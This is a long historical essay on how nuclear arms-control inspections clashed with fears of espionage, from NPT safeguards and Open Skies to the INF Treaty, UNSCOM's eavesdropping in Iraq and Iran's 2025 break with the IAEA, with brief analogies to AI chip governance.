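If a plant opens the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 307 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats about 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so 3 kg is not alarming by itself. It might be stuck in the pipes or stolen, or the scales might be slightly wrong. To decide which, the inspector wants to know where material builds up in the process, how much the plant loses at each step and how well it measures. A competitor would pay for the same information, and the inspector might come from a competitor's country or from the Soviet bloc.

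West German engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre worked on a technical answer in which inspectors could use instruments to measure material as it passed certain "strategic points" and leave the equipment between them alone. The treaty's preamble endorses this idea. The standard IAEA agreement of 1971 normally limits routine inspections to such points and lets a government reject a particular inspector. West Germany and its partners also won the right to keep Euratom, the European Community's own inspectorate, and have the IAEA verify its findings. Japan then insisted on terms as good as Euratom's.

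### Johnson's offer of December 1967

None of this addressed the complaint that American companies were exempt. On December 2, 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, Johnson promised that once the treaty's safeguards applied to other countries, the IAEA could inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those with "direct national security significance". He said the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

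The offer had little value as a check on weapons. Safeguards are meant to detect whether a country is secretly turning civilian material into bombs, but the United States was making thousands of bombs openly, in plants that the offer excluded. An inspector sent to a civilian reactor in Oregon would therefore have been more useful almost anywhere else. The United States could also withdraw a civilian plant from the list.

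The promise was a better answer to the West Germans and Japanese. If inspection threatened trade secrets, American firms such as General Electric and Westinghouse would run the same risk. The promise also gave Washington a reason to want inspectors who could keep secrets and did not interfere.

The American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in December 1980, thirteen years after the speech. Washington listed more than 200 civilian facilities, but the agency was short of money and picked only a handful at a time to inspect. Although the burden was equal in principle, West German and Japanese plants took up far more of the inspectors' days.

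West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, and Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. Both accepted the treaty before any American plant came under the new agreement. Johnson's promise probably helped, because it removed an objection that was easy to explain to voters. But the Euratom compromise, American pressure and a change of government in Bonn also helped, and it's hard to say how much each contributed. The Soviet Union did not open any of its civilian plants to inspection until the mid-1980s.

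### Who gives up what first

The NPT has about 190 members and the Baruch Plan failed, even though the plan would eventually have put all states on equal terms and the treaty might never do so. This is partly because the NPT required little of the United States and the Soviet Union, the two governments most able to block it. The treaty's opponents had less power, and many had no bomb programme to protect.

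Baruch could have paired the steps, for example by halting bomb production when the uranium survey began and destroying some bombs when the authority took over its first plants. The Soviet Union proposed in 1948 that the ban and the controls begin simultaneously, according to the official Soviet history, and the United States refused. By then the Soviet Union was a year away from having a bomb, and the two governments still disagreed about how closely inspectors could look.

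Pairing steps is harder when some of them cannot be undone. The United States could have rebuilt a destroyed bomb, because its scientists would still have known how. But neither side could have taken back information once it had shared it, whether that was a map of Soviet uranium mines or American production methods. An early cut in the American stockpile would therefore have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed, and might have been a fairer exchange for early access to Soviet territory. It probably would not have changed Stalin's mind, but it would have made it harder for Molotov to argue against the plan in his speech.

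Johnson's offer to accept his own rule addressed the complaint about trade secrets but not India's complaint about the bombs. Amodei's 2026 pacing proposal resembles both precedents. Like Baruch, he wanted the restrictions on his rival to come first and the joint limits later. Like Johnson, he accepted inspection before the rule bound anyone else, by inviting outside evaluators into Anthropic. That is a fair reply to a competitor who suspects him of wanting rules only for others, but it does not address Beijing's complaint about the chips.

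## Inspection called espionage: Open Skies, the test ban and the INF Treaty

The Soviet Union continued to object to foreign inspectors for four decades after the Baruch Plan. It called American inspection proposals espionage in 1955 and again in 1961. In 1987 it signed the INF Treaty, which let Americans live beside one of its missile factories and check what left it.

### Eisenhower's offer at Geneva

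President Dwight Eisenhower made the first of these proposals at a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (Eisenhower, 1955), he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. A country preparing a massive nuclear attack would have trouble hiding it from regular flights, so each side could relax if it saw nothing unusual. Eisenhower admitted that nobody had found a sure way to verify that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. The plan, soon known as Open Skies, would warn of an attack but not limit anyone's arms.

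Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, rejected the plan at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would merely help intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and that the way to ease tension was to reduce arms. Eisenhower remarked that Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Both Soviet leaders replied that this was true in wartime.

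Khrushchev politely told Eisenhower that he believed him sincere. But a week later Eisenhower told his advisers that Khrushchev had also called the plan mainly a propaganda move, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The day after the buffet, Khrushchev said that some people made proposals at conferences knowing others would reject them. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that he had not meant the president.

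Premier Nikolai Bulganin made the rejection official on August 4, arguing that a government could hide anything from a camera in such a large country. Pravda denounced the plan as "spying", as Time recalled two years later. Both complaints could be true, because planes could have found airfields and factories while missing a stock of bombs in a shed. Eisenhower himself had conceded to Zhukov, the day before his speech, that no inspector could find five hundred hidden bombs.

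### Eisenhower's private reasons

Declassified American records support part of Khrushchev's charge. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast* (1955) records that Eisenhower told British leaders on July 20 he would accept mutual overflights. He did not think the United States would lose anything by them, because the Soviets already knew where American bases were. He pointed out that a published American report contained a map of the Hanford plutonium works.

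Americans knew much less about Soviet bases than the Soviets knew about American ones. *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, a historian's essay based on declassified records, quotes Eisenhower as saying that the Open Skies flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians". It also finds that American officials expected Moscow to refuse. American strategy at the time allowed a nuclear first strike, so photographs of Soviet airfields would also have helped American bombers target them. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded those bombers, said he could mount a surprise attack "no matter how much overflight was going on".

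McDonnell's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) traces Open Skies to a panel of specialists who met in June 1955 to look for ways of "exploiting Communist bloc vulnerabilities". He argues that the United States stood to gain either way, because it would get useful photographs if the Soviets accepted, and they would look like enemies of peace if they refused.

Other evidence suggests that Eisenhower also meant what he said. In private, at the National Security Council meeting, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the plan as a "propaganda stunt" and to wait at least a month before criticising Moscow for not accepting it. Eisenhower was willing to adopt some Soviet inspection proposals in return, and in October Washington offered to extend the flights to countries where it had bases. He seems to have wanted protection from surprise attack while knowing that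 the Soviet Union would have to give up far more than the United States under his plan. If so, Khrushchev was right about both the intelligence and the president's sincerity.

### The U-2 flights

The United States then took the photographs without permission. Its new spy plane, the U-2, could fly higher than Soviet fighters and first flew in August 1955, within weeks of the summit. The Cold War Museum quotes Eisenhower as saying he would give Open Skies one try and "fly the U-2" if Moscow refused. The quotation is second-hand, but the programme was already under way when he made the offer.

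The first U-2 flew over the Soviet Union on July 4, 1956, and the CIA eventually flew 24 such missions, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. Soviet radar tracked the early flights, and Moscow protested within days. Eisenhower privately admitted that if Soviet planes flew over the United States, "the reaction would be drastic".

The photographs nevertheless gave Washington the reassurance Eisenhower had hoped for. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of a new heavy bomber. U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases that July and found none of them, so the White House could refuse to buy extra bombers to catch up. But the flights also exposed a weakness Khrushchev had been hiding. A country with fewer weapons than its rival has a real military reason for secrecy, because bluffing may be part of its defence.

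In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. From then on, Soviet diplomats could cite a proven case of American spying whenever they objected to inspectors.

### Earthquakes and secret explosions

By then the two governments and Britain were also arguing over inspectors in talks to ban nuclear tests. The talks began in 1958, and all three countries stopped testing while they negotiated. The pause lasted nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

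Explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect. For underground explosions they need seismometers, which measure vibrations in the ground, and the difficulty is telling a bomb from an earthquake:

1. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so every station should first record a push away from the source.
2. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. One clear pull rules out an explosion.
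3. If the event is small, ordinary ground vibration can drown out the first movement. Seismologists then know roughly where something happened but not what it was.

Inspectors could settle a doubtful case by going to the place, looking for a shaft or radioactive gas, and drilling if necessary.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs designed a network of about 180 monitoring posts to detect nuclear tests. The Soviet scientists accepted the system, as the former American diplomat James Goodby recalls in an essay for the Hoover Institution. But both sides' scientists had data from only one fully contained underground explosion. American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than they had expected, so monitors would mistake more explosions for earthquakes. The American physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a huge cavern, which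 would reduce its signal by a factor of up to 300. These problems were real, and Americans who wanted to continue testing welcomed them, but Soviet negotiators suspected the Americans of inventing them.

### Seven inspections against three

The dispute gradually narrowed to how many inspections a year each country would have to accept. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its earlier offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* covers most of the bargaining.

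| Date | Annual inspections Washington wanted | Annual inspections Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Khrushchev renewed his offer in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, that a few inspections would be enough. In Dean's account (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*), Kuznetsov was the one who asked about two or three. Kennedy replied to Khrushchev that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten. Khrushchev later complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed this would secure a treaty, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish.

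Some arithmetic shows what was at stake. Suppose that seismologists could not explain 50 Soviet events in a year, and that five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose n of the 50 at random, their chance of visiting at least one test would be

1 − C(45, n) ÷ C(50, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance is 55% with seven inspections and 28% with three. The difference matters, but inspectors would not choose at random. They would use other intelligence to pick the most suspicious events, and a Soviet leader might have thought even a 28% chance of exposure too high.

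The espionage charge was weak against inspections on this scale. If each team searched 500 square kilometres, the seven inspections Washington wanted would cover less than 0.02% of the Soviet Union. American satellites were already photographing far more, and the first successful one, in August 1960, had covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that Moscow, by offering three inspections, had in effect admitted that a few would not hurt it, and that Washington, by asking for only seven, had admitted that it needed very few.

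The two leaders still could not agree on the number of inspections. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where some members thought seven was already too low, and his own officials disagreed about the number, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev had already used some of his political influence to offer three. They had also not agreed on what an inspection would involve. The Americans wanted to settle how large an area a team could search and how it would travel, while the Soviets wanted to fix the number first. Those details mattered more for espionage than the number did, since three teams free to fly around the country could learn more than seven confined to small areas.

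### A treaty without inspectors

In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, according to ADST (2016), an American diplomatic history association. Western governments had long favoured such a ban as a fallback. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty 21 days later.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but does not provide for inspectors. Each country checks compliance with its "national technical means", which are the satellites, seismometers, aircraft and other sensors that it operates itself. No country had to admit foreign inspectors, so there were none to accuse of espionage.

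In exchange, Washington and Moscow gave up a ban on underground tests, the part that might have slowed the arms race most. They moved their testing underground and carried out well over a thousand more tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries went on developing new warheads.

In 1962 Moscow asked the United Nations to outlaw spying from space, but it dropped the demand in 1963, when it had spy satellites of its own. According to American Heritage, both governments decided that they gained more from watching each other freely, so they accepted much of Eisenhower's idea without signing anything. In 1972 they formally promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, which included spy satellites.

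### What changed under Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending and revive the Soviet economy. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes his concessions to this effort to limit military competition. He also wanted the United States to remove its Pershing II missiles from West Germany, because they could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Earlier Soviet leaders had given Washington an easy reason to reject their proposals by refusing inspectors. The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 then showed that secrecy could harm the Soviet Union itself. Gorbachev thought these considerations mattered more than the risk that inspectors would learn military secrets.

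The first result was the Stockholm agreement of September 1986 among 35 countries in Europe and North America. If one country suspected another of holding a large military exercise without proper notice, it could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. Inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and stay for up to 48 hours. American officers used this right in August 1987 to observe Soviet troops near Minsk.

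Meanwhile, private scientists had returned to the problem of underground tests. On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project was meant to show that verification was not an obstacle to a test ban. By mid-July, American scientists had installed about a dozen instruments in Kazakhstan, near Semipalatinsk. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) describes this as the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

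The project also bore on an American accusation that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit of 150 kilotons set by a 1974 treaty. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude with a formula like

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons),

where a depends on the local rock. The hard, old rock under Semipalatinsk carries vibrations better than the ground under the American test site in Nevada. If a is 0.3 higher in Kazakhstan, an analyst who uses the Nevada figure will overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of

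10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.5.

A lawful explosion of 100 kilotons would then look like 250. Measurements in Kazakhstan helped seismologists correct the error.

In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with showing that the accusations were mistaken. They also credit it with breaking the deadlock in the talks, which is probably too generous, since Gorbachev had offered on-site inspection in January 1986, before the scientists signed their agreement. Soviet officials also had the Americans switch off the instruments during Soviet tests, which resumed in 1987. But the project did show that foreigners could work near a secret site with equipment that recorded little besides vibrations in the ground. A location check on an AI chip similarly records little besides where the chip is.

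### Inspectors at the factory gate

Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty provided for several kinds of inspection:

- Each side counted the missiles at the other's listed bases, starting on July 1, 1988, and later watched their destruction.
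- Each side could inspect listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for the last five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That allowed up to 185 such visits in 13 years.
- Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviets went to Magna, Utah.

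The Americans chose the factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, in an area then closed to foreigners (The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). It had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, and satellite images could not reliably show which was inside a closed container. The Americans therefore measured departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They could also X-ray containers and look inside a few each year, but they could not wander around the factory.

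In March 1990, the Soviets sent several missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them with the X-ray machine. The two sides had not agreed on how to operate the machine, and the Soviets worried that its images might reveal more about the SS-25 than the treaty required. The two governments settled the dispute by agreeing on detailed procedures, and the monitoring continued.

### Washington's second thoughts

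The United States had originally asked for much broader inspection rights. Its draft treaty of March 1987 would have let inspectors visit almost any suspicious site at short notice, which officials called "anywhere, anytime" inspection. Many in Washington expected the Soviet Union to refuse, but Soviet officials accepted the principle and said it should also apply to private American weapons plants and American bases in allied countries.

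American intelligence agencies and military officials then had to imagine Soviet inspectors arriving at secret sites that had nothing to do with the banned missiles. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser that summer, acknowledged that the idea became harder when officials thought about applying it to the United States. In August Washington dropped the demand. Time reported that Gennadi Gerasimov, a Soviet spokesman, praised the change and said diplomats could now solve the remaining problems.

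The wish to protect American secrets explains Washington's retreat on inspection better than the administration's own account does. The administration pointed out that in July Gorbachev had accepted a worldwide ban in place of an earlier plan that let each side keep 100 warheads, so inspectors no longer had to check whether a country had a few missiles too many. That is a good reason for simpler counting, but it does not explain why Washington gave up searches for hidden missiles, which are just as hard to find under a total ban. In August Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, still called for very strict verification, citing past Soviet treaty violations.

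Inspectors could therefore visit only the places that the treaty listed. An American inspection official said in a talk published by the National Academies that this was not an "anyplace, anytime" system. A critic in the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* pointed out that satellites and electronic eavesdropping would provide the suspicions behind any challenge. Inspections made each government more confident about known bases and factories, but each still relied on its own intelligence to find unknown ones.

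The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Because no inspectors were entitled to examine the missile, the United States relied largely on intelligence that it did not want to publish in full. Russia denied the accusation and made its own, and the treaty ended in 2019.

### The Open Skies Treaty of 1992

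President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal in May 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating in February 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. Soviet negotiators at first wanted to keep parts of the country closed. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia agreed to open all its territory, and the United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the Open Skies Treaty on March 24, 1992. It took effect in 2002.

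The 1992 treaty addressed the charge of espionage in ways that Eisenhower's brief offer had not. Members could use only approved types of sensor, and their photographs could show objects no smaller than about 30 cm, which is enough to recognise a tank but not to read a document. Officials from the host country could examine the aircraft beforehand and fly on board. No country had to accept more than a fixed number of flights a year. Any member could also buy copies of the pictures, so a country without satellites could see the same evidence as the United States.

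These rules did not end the suspicion. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over the Kaliningrad region and near its border with Georgia, which was reasonable because the treaty opens a country's whole territory. But in May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also alleged that Moscow seemed to be using the photographs to target American and European infrastructure. In 1955 Khrushchev had feared that the United States would use its photographs the same way. Russia could have used the pictures for targeting, but it had its own satellites and could buy sharp commercial images, so the flights probably added little. The Stimson Center was surprised that some senior American officers objected to an uncomfortable degree of transparency, since transparency was the treaty's main purpose.

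The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on November 22, 2020, against the wishes of many allies. Pompeo said the country was "more secure" as a result (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*). Russia's Foreign Ministry called the American reasons a "fictitious pretext" (The Moscow Times, *The Open Skies Treaty*).

Russia now worried that the United States would spy on it through allies, which could still photograph Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. It asked the remaining members to promise not to share the data and to allow flights over American bases in their countries, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The complaint about unequal exposure was fair, although Russia's own restrictions had helped cause the American withdrawal. President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's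 departure in June 2021, after the Biden administration had decided not to rejoin (Rammer 2021, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*). Russia left that December. The treaty still has 32 members, but it no longer allows flights over the United States or Russia, the two countries covered by Eisenhower's offer.

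## When inspectors were used for spying: Iraq, and Iran's accusations

Before 1987, Soviet leaders called inspectors spies, but most of those inspectors never entered the Soviet Union, so nobody could test the charge. UN inspectors entered Iraq in the 1990s, and American intelligence agencies used their presence to listen to Iraqi communications. Iran has kept inspectors away from its main nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, and it also says it is protecting its security.

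### How UNSCOM came to depend on lent intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 km. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere at any time, a right that the United States had decided in 1987 not to give Soviet inspectors on its own territory.

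Many Council members expected the work to take about a year, and UNSCOM began without a formal budget, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced it. Governments therefore supplied and paid nearly all the inspectors, and also lent equipment. In a United Nations oral history, a former official recalls French protective suits, British computers and German helicopter support. The United States lent a U-2, the type of spy plane the Soviet Union had shot down in 1960, and had it painted in UN colours.

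Time reported in January 1999 that UNSCOM never had its own intelligence section. UNSCOM relied on governments for satellite photographs and for experts in weapons and intelligence. The United States sent people with such backgrounds, and so did Russia, whose contribution included a senior KGB officer.

### From portable scanners to automated monitors

UNSCOM needed this help because Iraq was hiding weapons material from it. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, defected to Jordan and described an elaborate concealment system. The security forces that moved and hid the material also guarded Saddam. Lippman and Gellman (1999) explain in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that these forces used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for hidden weapons would also hear about Saddam's protection.

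Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer who worked as an UNSCOM inspector, asked Israeli intelligence for portable scanners and recorders. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the devices around Iraq and recorded Iraqi guards warning weapons sites that a team was on its way and telling staff what to hide. The inspectors sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding and translation. The translations arrived too late to help with the inspection under way, but UNSCOM learned from them how the concealment worked.

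Ekéus told Security Council members in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also produce information about Saddam's whereabouts. Ritter said that if his team found anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it" (Lynch, 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*).

In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. American agents entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and hid automated monitors there, which sent the intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency in Maryland. Washington allowed only Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekéus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. The agency gave UNSCOM partial transcripts instead of the complete ones Israel had supplied, so UNSCOM could no longer tell what its own operation was collecting.

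### What Washington admitted

The first detailed press reports appeared on January 6, 1999, three weeks after the inspectors left Iraq. Some came from people close to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. American officials suspected Annan's staff of leaking the story to get rid of Butler, according to Time, but within two days they had confirmed much of it.

U.S. officials acknowledged that the United States had intercepted the communications of Saddam's security forces and kept some of the material, including information that might help destabilise his government. They called this a byproduct of helping UNSCOM (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Other officials blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its weapons and its president (Arms Control Today, *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*). One White House aide told Time, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was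 to spy on Iraq."

The aide had a point, because inspectors can hardly find hidden weapons without learning things the host wants to conceal. But the Security Council had authorised them to look for banned weapons, and Washington was also trying to weaken the Iraqi government. Once American officials alone decided which intercepts were relevant, UNSCOM had to trust them to pass on everything it needed. Its staff became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to look at the raw material in Maryland.

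A second operation, which the *Washington Post* reported on March 2, 1999, is harder to defend. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. Sources the newspaper described as knowledgeable American officials said the technicians also hid antennas in that equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike in the first operation, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and the information they gathered had nothing to do with banned weapons. The excuse about shared radio frequencies therefore does not apply.

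The evidence for the second operation is also weaker, because it came from unnamed officials and Washington did not confirm their account. White House spokesman David Leavy said only that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Annan, Butler and Ekéus said they had known nothing about the operation.

### What remained in dispute

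- Why the United States took over the eavesdropping in 1998. Ritter said it "bullied" its way in and pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw. American officials said that Ekéus and Butler had feared for inspectors' lives if Iraqis found the portable equipment.
- Whether UNSCOM still benefited. Ritter said that the Americans had not given the inspectors a single briefing by the time he resigned in August 1998. The officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, whom the Justice Department was investigating over classified information, but not UNSCOM.
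- Whether the intercepts helped choose bombing targets. In December 1998 American and British forces struck the headquarters of several Iraqi organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating. Officials conceded to Time that the intercepts could have provided details about targets, but said they had helped only moderately.
- Whether the CIA used an inspection to support a coup attempt in June 1996. Ritter wrote that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team at the time and might have organised the coup. He did not offer proof of all his claims, CBS News noted.

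Ritter had fallen out with Washington, so his account calls for some caution. Ekéus is a stronger witness because he had approved the scanners and often criticised Iraq harshly. In July 2002 he told Swedish radio that the United States had tried to use the inspections to learn where Saddam was. He also said there had been attempts to provoke crises that could justify military action, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002). At other times, he said, Washington had pressed teams to call off searches because it did not want a confrontation. He said Russia had also tried to manipulate UNSCOM, and that he had resisted such pressure.

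Ekéus believed that American concern about Iraqi weapons had been genuine in the first years. According to the Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*, he did not make clear which incidents happened while he was in charge and which happened under Butler.

### A self-serving charge that was partly true

Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years. It said UNSCOM cared more about collecting intelligence, perhaps for an attack, than about disarmament. It also said inspectors would always ask for more, because their real purpose was to prolong economic sanctions. For a time, it banned American inspectors.

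Iraqi officials had good reason to want the inspectors out whether or not they were spies. In 1991 the government did not declare a biological weapons programme that had involved about 30 facilities. It also destroyed many weapons and records without UN witnesses, which made a full count impossible. In the mid-1990s it admitted to a policy of concealment and deception. If UNSCOM had believed the charge of espionage and stayed away from the security forces, it would have lost its best way of learning how Iraq hid its weapons.

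The inspectors had started eavesdropping because of Iraq's concealment, and this made Iraq's accusation of spying true. Saddam probably did fear for his life. An American-led search after the 2003 invasion found no weapons of mass destruction (SIPRI, *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*). Some of the secrecy that inspectors noticed in the late 1990s may therefore have hidden Saddam's movements rather than weapons, and the inspectors would have had trouble telling the difference.

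In September 2002 Iraq asked the UN to circulate its foreign minister's letter about Ekéus's remarks as a Security Council document (Aldouri, 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*). By then, inspectors had been absent from Iraq for almost four years, and the United States was threatening war.

Baghdad had stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October, before American officials confirmed any spying, so the disclosures did not drive UNSCOM out of Iraq. Ekéus later blamed the commission's failure entirely on divisions in the Security Council (Scoblic and Rice, 2000, *Shifting Priorities*), where France, Russia and China wanted to lift the sanctions. He was defending his own organisation and was probably too quick to dismiss other causes. The scandal made it much harder to argue that UNSCOM should return.

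### UNMOVIC's reforms

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended replacing experts lent by governments with UN employees wherever possible, while making inspections, if anything, more intrusive. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the inspectors | Mostly their own governments | The UN, with few exceptions |
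| Intelligence | Close cooperation with several governments | Governments could send it but not receive it |
| Satellite pictures | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |
| Surveillance planes | A U-2, lent free | A U-2 and a Mirage, lent free |
| Training | Mostly on the job | Several weeks before deployment |

UNMOVIC's plan (United Nations, 2000) required the flow of intelligence to be "one-way only". Only Blix and one office would receive information from governments, and the office's head would share sensitive items only with people Blix named. The office could ask a government to clarify a report or tell it what information would be useful. The separation was not complete, because even a question can reveal what an inspector suspects, but governments could no longer expect transcripts or inspection results in return for their help.

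Ekéus disputed that UNMOVIC was any more of a UN operation than UNSCOM. He said his inspectors had signed contracts with the same obligations as other UN field staff. Lynch reports that they also had to promise never to reveal their findings to their governments. These promises had not prevented the scandal. That is a good argument for having the UN pay inspectors, since an inspector who relies on a government for a salary and the next job has a reason to please it. But an intelligence agency could still secretly recruit an inspector paid by the UN.

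UNMOVIC began inspections in Iraq on November 27, 2002, and carried out 731 of them at 411 sites in less than four months. UNMOVIC said its staff came from so many countries that Iraq could not accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. Although the reforms had removed much of the evidence for spying, Saddam still had reasons to make the charge, and he accused the new inspectors of intelligence work in a speech in January 2003.

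The one-way rule had drawbacks. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, warned that inspectors often needed to share information with governments. For example, if they found a machine that could make either medicines or weapons, they might ask the supplier country what it had sold. UNMOVIC later acknowledged that the rule may have discouraged some governments from sending intelligence. It still received some useful tips, including one that led inspectors to a stash of documents, although Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that they never found another.

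The reforms also left a technical gap. UNMOVIC's review says that a member state helped provide the encryption for the inspectors' messages, and that protecting these from Iraq mattered more than protecting them from the countries best at breaking codes. Such a country might therefore have read the messages without placing anyone on an inspection team.

UNMOVIC did not have time to finish its work because the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Its independence made its findings more trustworthy, but SIPRI argues that governments in Washington and elsewhere ignored much of what the inspectors had learned.

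### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

The IAEA's position in Iran differs from UNSCOM's in Iraq. Most IAEA inspectors are the agency's own employees, which is the main protection that UNMOVIC introduced. The agency also inspects under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran joined voluntarily, while UNSCOM worked under terms that the Security Council imposed after a war.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war. The following month Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Further attacks hit nuclear facilities in a war that began on February 28, 2026.

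"Security concerns" can mean the fear that inspectors and their hosts might be killed in an air raid, or the fear that an enemy could use what the inspectors learn. In Iraq, American agencies had to add monitors and antennas to collect what they wanted, but in Iran the inspectors' ordinary findings would be useful enough to an enemy. The IAEA has to know where enriched uranium is to account for it, and an enemy would need the same information to bomb it.

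The strikes do not show that such information leaked. Israel and the United States have satellites, spies and electronic surveillance of their own, and Iran had declared some of its nuclear sites long before they took place. Proving a leak would require evidence that someone passed inspection data to the attackers. In UNSCOM's case, American officials themselves supplied much of the evidence. Their admissions make Iranian suspicion easier to understand, but UNSCOM was a different organisation with different staff.

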